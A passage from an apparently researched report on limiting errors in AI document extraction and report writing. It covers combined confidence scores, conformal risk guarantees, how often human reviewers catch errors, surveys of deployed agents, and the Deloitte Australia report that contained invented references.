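In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger test from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. They used Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to extract fields from public collections of invoices and advertising order forms. Their system combines three groups of signals: whether the text is legible, whether the value sits where that field appeared on similar past documents, and whether it passes content rules and matches the other model's answer. The table shows the share of values that could skip review at three error targets.

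| Documents | Confidence score | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | Stated by the better model | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| Real invoices | Combined signals, both models | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | Stated by the better model | 1.4% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | Combined signals, both models | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising forms | Stated by the better model | 1.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
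| Advertising forms | Combined signals, both models | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless for this purpose, while a large share of values could be accepted using the combined score. But these error targets are very loose for financial work. At 200 per error, a 5% error rate costs 10 per accepted value on average, five times the cost of a review.

Inaccurate extraction accounted for much of the limit. On the real invoices, only 52–54% of the extracted values matched the reference answers, so at a 10% target a single model could have at most 57–60% accepted. The combined signals achieved 39–43% with one model, so a better score could have raised the share somewhat. On the synthetic invoices, they achieved 66–71%, almost exactly the maximum, so only more accurate extraction could have raised the share. Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, because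 the scoring required names and addresses to match exactly apart from punctuation, accents and capitals.

The system also depends on familiar layouts. The number of similar past documents was the strongest signal, so a supplier's first invoice will usually go to a person for review. This suits a bank that handles the same forms every day, but a company with many one-off suppliers would gain much less.

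### Statistical guarantees

A threshold that kept errors below 1% on past documents may have done so by luck. Conformal risk control and related methods address this by requiring enough evidence that the true error rate is below the target. They need records with known answers that were not used to build the score.

Suppose 1,000 values in such a set score above a proposed threshold, and five are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, five or fewer errors would occur only about 7% of the time. The company can therefore accept the threshold at 90% confidence. With six errors, the chance would be about 13%, and the threshold would fail. If the company tests many thresholds and keeps the best one, it needs a further correction, because one may pass by chance.

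This calculation treats each value as independent evidence, but errors cluster within documents. Gurram found that clustering roughly halved the amount of evidence in the 13,859 receipt values from Claude Sonnet 5. Training a flexible confidence model and choosing its threshold on the same values was a more serious fault. When Gurram did this, the error rate among accepted values averaged 12.7% against a target of 10%, and exceeded the target in 95% of trials. Using separate documents for each step brought the average back below 10%.

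The table shows how much automation remained as the guarantee became stricter. Each row averages results over 40 random splits of the receipts into calibration and test sets, with a target of 10%.

| Promise | Values accepted | Errors among them | Trials above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% errors on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if values are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
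| The same, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row uses a better confidence score than the others, so the drop from 31.8% is not entirely due to the stronger guarantee. The difference still matters to buyers, because a supplier could truthfully say that it keeps errors below 10% on average while almost half its customers saw a higher rate. The guarantee in the last row rests on the most realistic assumption, but the method accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 trials.

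Real errors were rarer than these figures suggest. Three people independently judged 149 values that a slightly simplified version of the first method had accepted. Two were wrong (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.2–4.8%). The automatic scoring overcounted errors, probably most of all among the high-confidence values that the system accepts. A company that calibrates on such automatic labels will send too many good records to review.

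All of these guarantees assume that new documents resemble the old ones. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix this. A monitor given the correct answer for every item certified none of the 16, but to supply those answers a company would have to do the reviews it wanted to avoid. A new supplier, language or scanner is therefore a reason to return to full review until the company has enough checked examples to set a new threshold.

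### Errors that reviewers miss

The 80% catch rate used earlier is an assumption. Catch rates for this kind of work are hard to find because studies of deployed systems tend to report how many teams use human review rather than how many errors the reviewers catch.

A low rate is plausible, though, because an invented due date looks like any other date, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 correct invoices may stop looking closely. Trusting a machine's answer too readily is called over-reliance. False alarms could encourage it, because if most of the flagged invoices are good, as in the GPT-6 Sol example, staff may start ignoring warnings.

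Reviewers also need the right evidence. A reviewer who sees the extracted record but not the invoice is much like the annotators in the tool-call experiment, who had only vague reference texts. It helps to show the relevant part of the page beside each value, if the software picks out the right text. For important fields, a company can also ask the reviewer to enter the value before seeing the model's answer, though this takes longer.

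A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate most directly by planting known errors among the records they review. If they catch 80 of 100, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, since a misspelled currency is much easier to spot than a delivery date in the due date field. Before the records reach the payments program, the company must also remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

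Accepted records need checking too, because an error with a high confidence score never reaches a reviewer. If 0.3% of accepted invoices are wrong, checking a random 100 a week will find an error about once every three weeks. That is too slow to detect a small change in the error rate, but the check would quickly reveal a jump to 10%.

### What deployed systems do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use, conducted between April and November 2025. Only 31 people answered the question about how they evaluated output. Human checking was the most common method, used by 74% of them (about 23 systems), while 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rules. Many used more than one method. The abstract says that deployed agents "depend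 primarily" on human evaluation, but the question can't show this because it allowed several answers.

In the interviews, every team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers. In two cases, the judge scored each answer, experts received the low-confidence answers, and staff checked a random sample of the rest. One of these systems helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. Its team learns of some errors only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money, so the random sample provides an earlier warning.

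Teams also limit the damage an unchecked error can do. About two thirds of the surveyed systems take at most about ten steps before a person intervenes. One agent that investigates faults in live software can write reports for engineers but cannot change the software. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal test set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions, so their systems' error rates are hard to know.

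The survey by Pan and colleagues is good evidence that human review is common among working systems, but it doesn't show whether review works. It also doesn't show how common review is across all companies, because the researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks and some companies could not take part because of their policies.

Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 deployments that companies considered successful. The median reported productivity gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample, compared with 30% where they approved every output. This difference is weak evidence of which arrangement is better, because companies choose full approval for riskier work. Lighter review also didn't always go with larger gains across types of work. Field service averaged an 80% gain with full approval,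 while claims processing averaged 50% with review of exceptions. The law requires doctors to approve every AI-written clinical note, even if reviewing only exceptions might save time.

One of their cases, a US logistics company, resembles the invoice example. The company receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone, and its system reads them and enters the data in its accounts. Staff on this work fell from seven to two, and the reported accuracy was 85%. First, the company had to cut hundreds of redundant invoice templates, and experienced staff reviewed thousands of outputs and explained each mistake. The company's president was content with 80% accuracy because the priority was to clear the backlog.

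The 85% accuracy figure alone can't show whether the system was a success, because the case study does not say whether it refers to fields or invoices, or what happens to the errors. Suppose it means that 15,000 invoices a year are wrong. If the system can identify them, two people could correct them at about 30 each per working day. If it can't, they would each have to check 200 invoices a day, or many errors would reach the accounts. At $200 per error, 15,000 errors would cost $3 million a year, while the company put the system's value at over $1 million.

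Accounts from consultancies and vendors are weaker evidence. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues at the accounting firm EY call wrong values in extraction the most often cited type of hallucination, but they give no count. To deal with invented references, they propose rules that block unsourced claims, along with human review, yet they also say that human verification does not scale to enterprise deployment. Much of the paper describes how EY proposes to manage the risk rather than giving evidence that its controls work.

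*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications software company. Exposure of customer data was the main reason for withdrawing an agent, followed by "hallucination or brand risk". Because that category combines a cause with a consequence, the survey can't show how often hallucination led to a rollback. Companies with the most mature controls had a higher rollback rate, at 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, but these companies may run more agents.

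In InfoQ's *The Platform Engineering Playbook for Production LLMs*, an engineer describes hallucinations in a system that made inventory recommendations. The solution was a shared platform for the company's language-model applications, with versioned prompts and enforced schemas. This platform makes faults easier to trace, but a schema can't show whether a recommendation is sound.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

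The best-documented incident involves a written report rather than database records. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$439,000 (about US$290,000) to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

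Outside readers found the errors. Correspondence released by DEWR includes a press enquiry relaying a welfare academic's concerns about the references. The *Australian Financial Review* published academics' suspicions on 22 August, and the Department of Finance then wrote to Deloitte about the footnotes. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025), the academic Christopher Rudge identified the errors as hallucinations.

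DEWR published a corrected version on 3 October. Its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Tadros and Karp found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted and the reference list rewritten. BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* reported that the new version also disclosed Deloitte's use of a set of tools based on GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. DEWR replaced the report with a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

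In a letter of apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". It did not specify which steps staff skipped or mention AI in the letter. Deloitte has admitted using GPT-4o, so hallucination is the likely cause of the errors, but the public record doesn't show how each one arose.

The missing check was to look up every reference in a library catalogue and search for the quotation in the court's judgment. This is a simple source match done by hand, and it doesn't require expertise in welfare law. A reviewer who read the report only for its argument could easily have missed the errors, because an invented reference looks much like a real one.

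In a smaller incident in January 2026, an Australian travel company published an AI-written blog that recommended nonexistent hot springs in northern Tasmania, TechTarget reported. A similar check, looking up each attraction on a map, would have prevented the mistake.

These cases show that invented content can get past a company's staff and reach its customers, but they don't show how often this happens. They came to light because outsiders could read the documents and had the knowledge or the motive to check them. Outsiders can't read a private database, so a company may discover an invented due date there only when a supplier complains about a late payment. If the invented date makes the payment early, there may never be a complaint.
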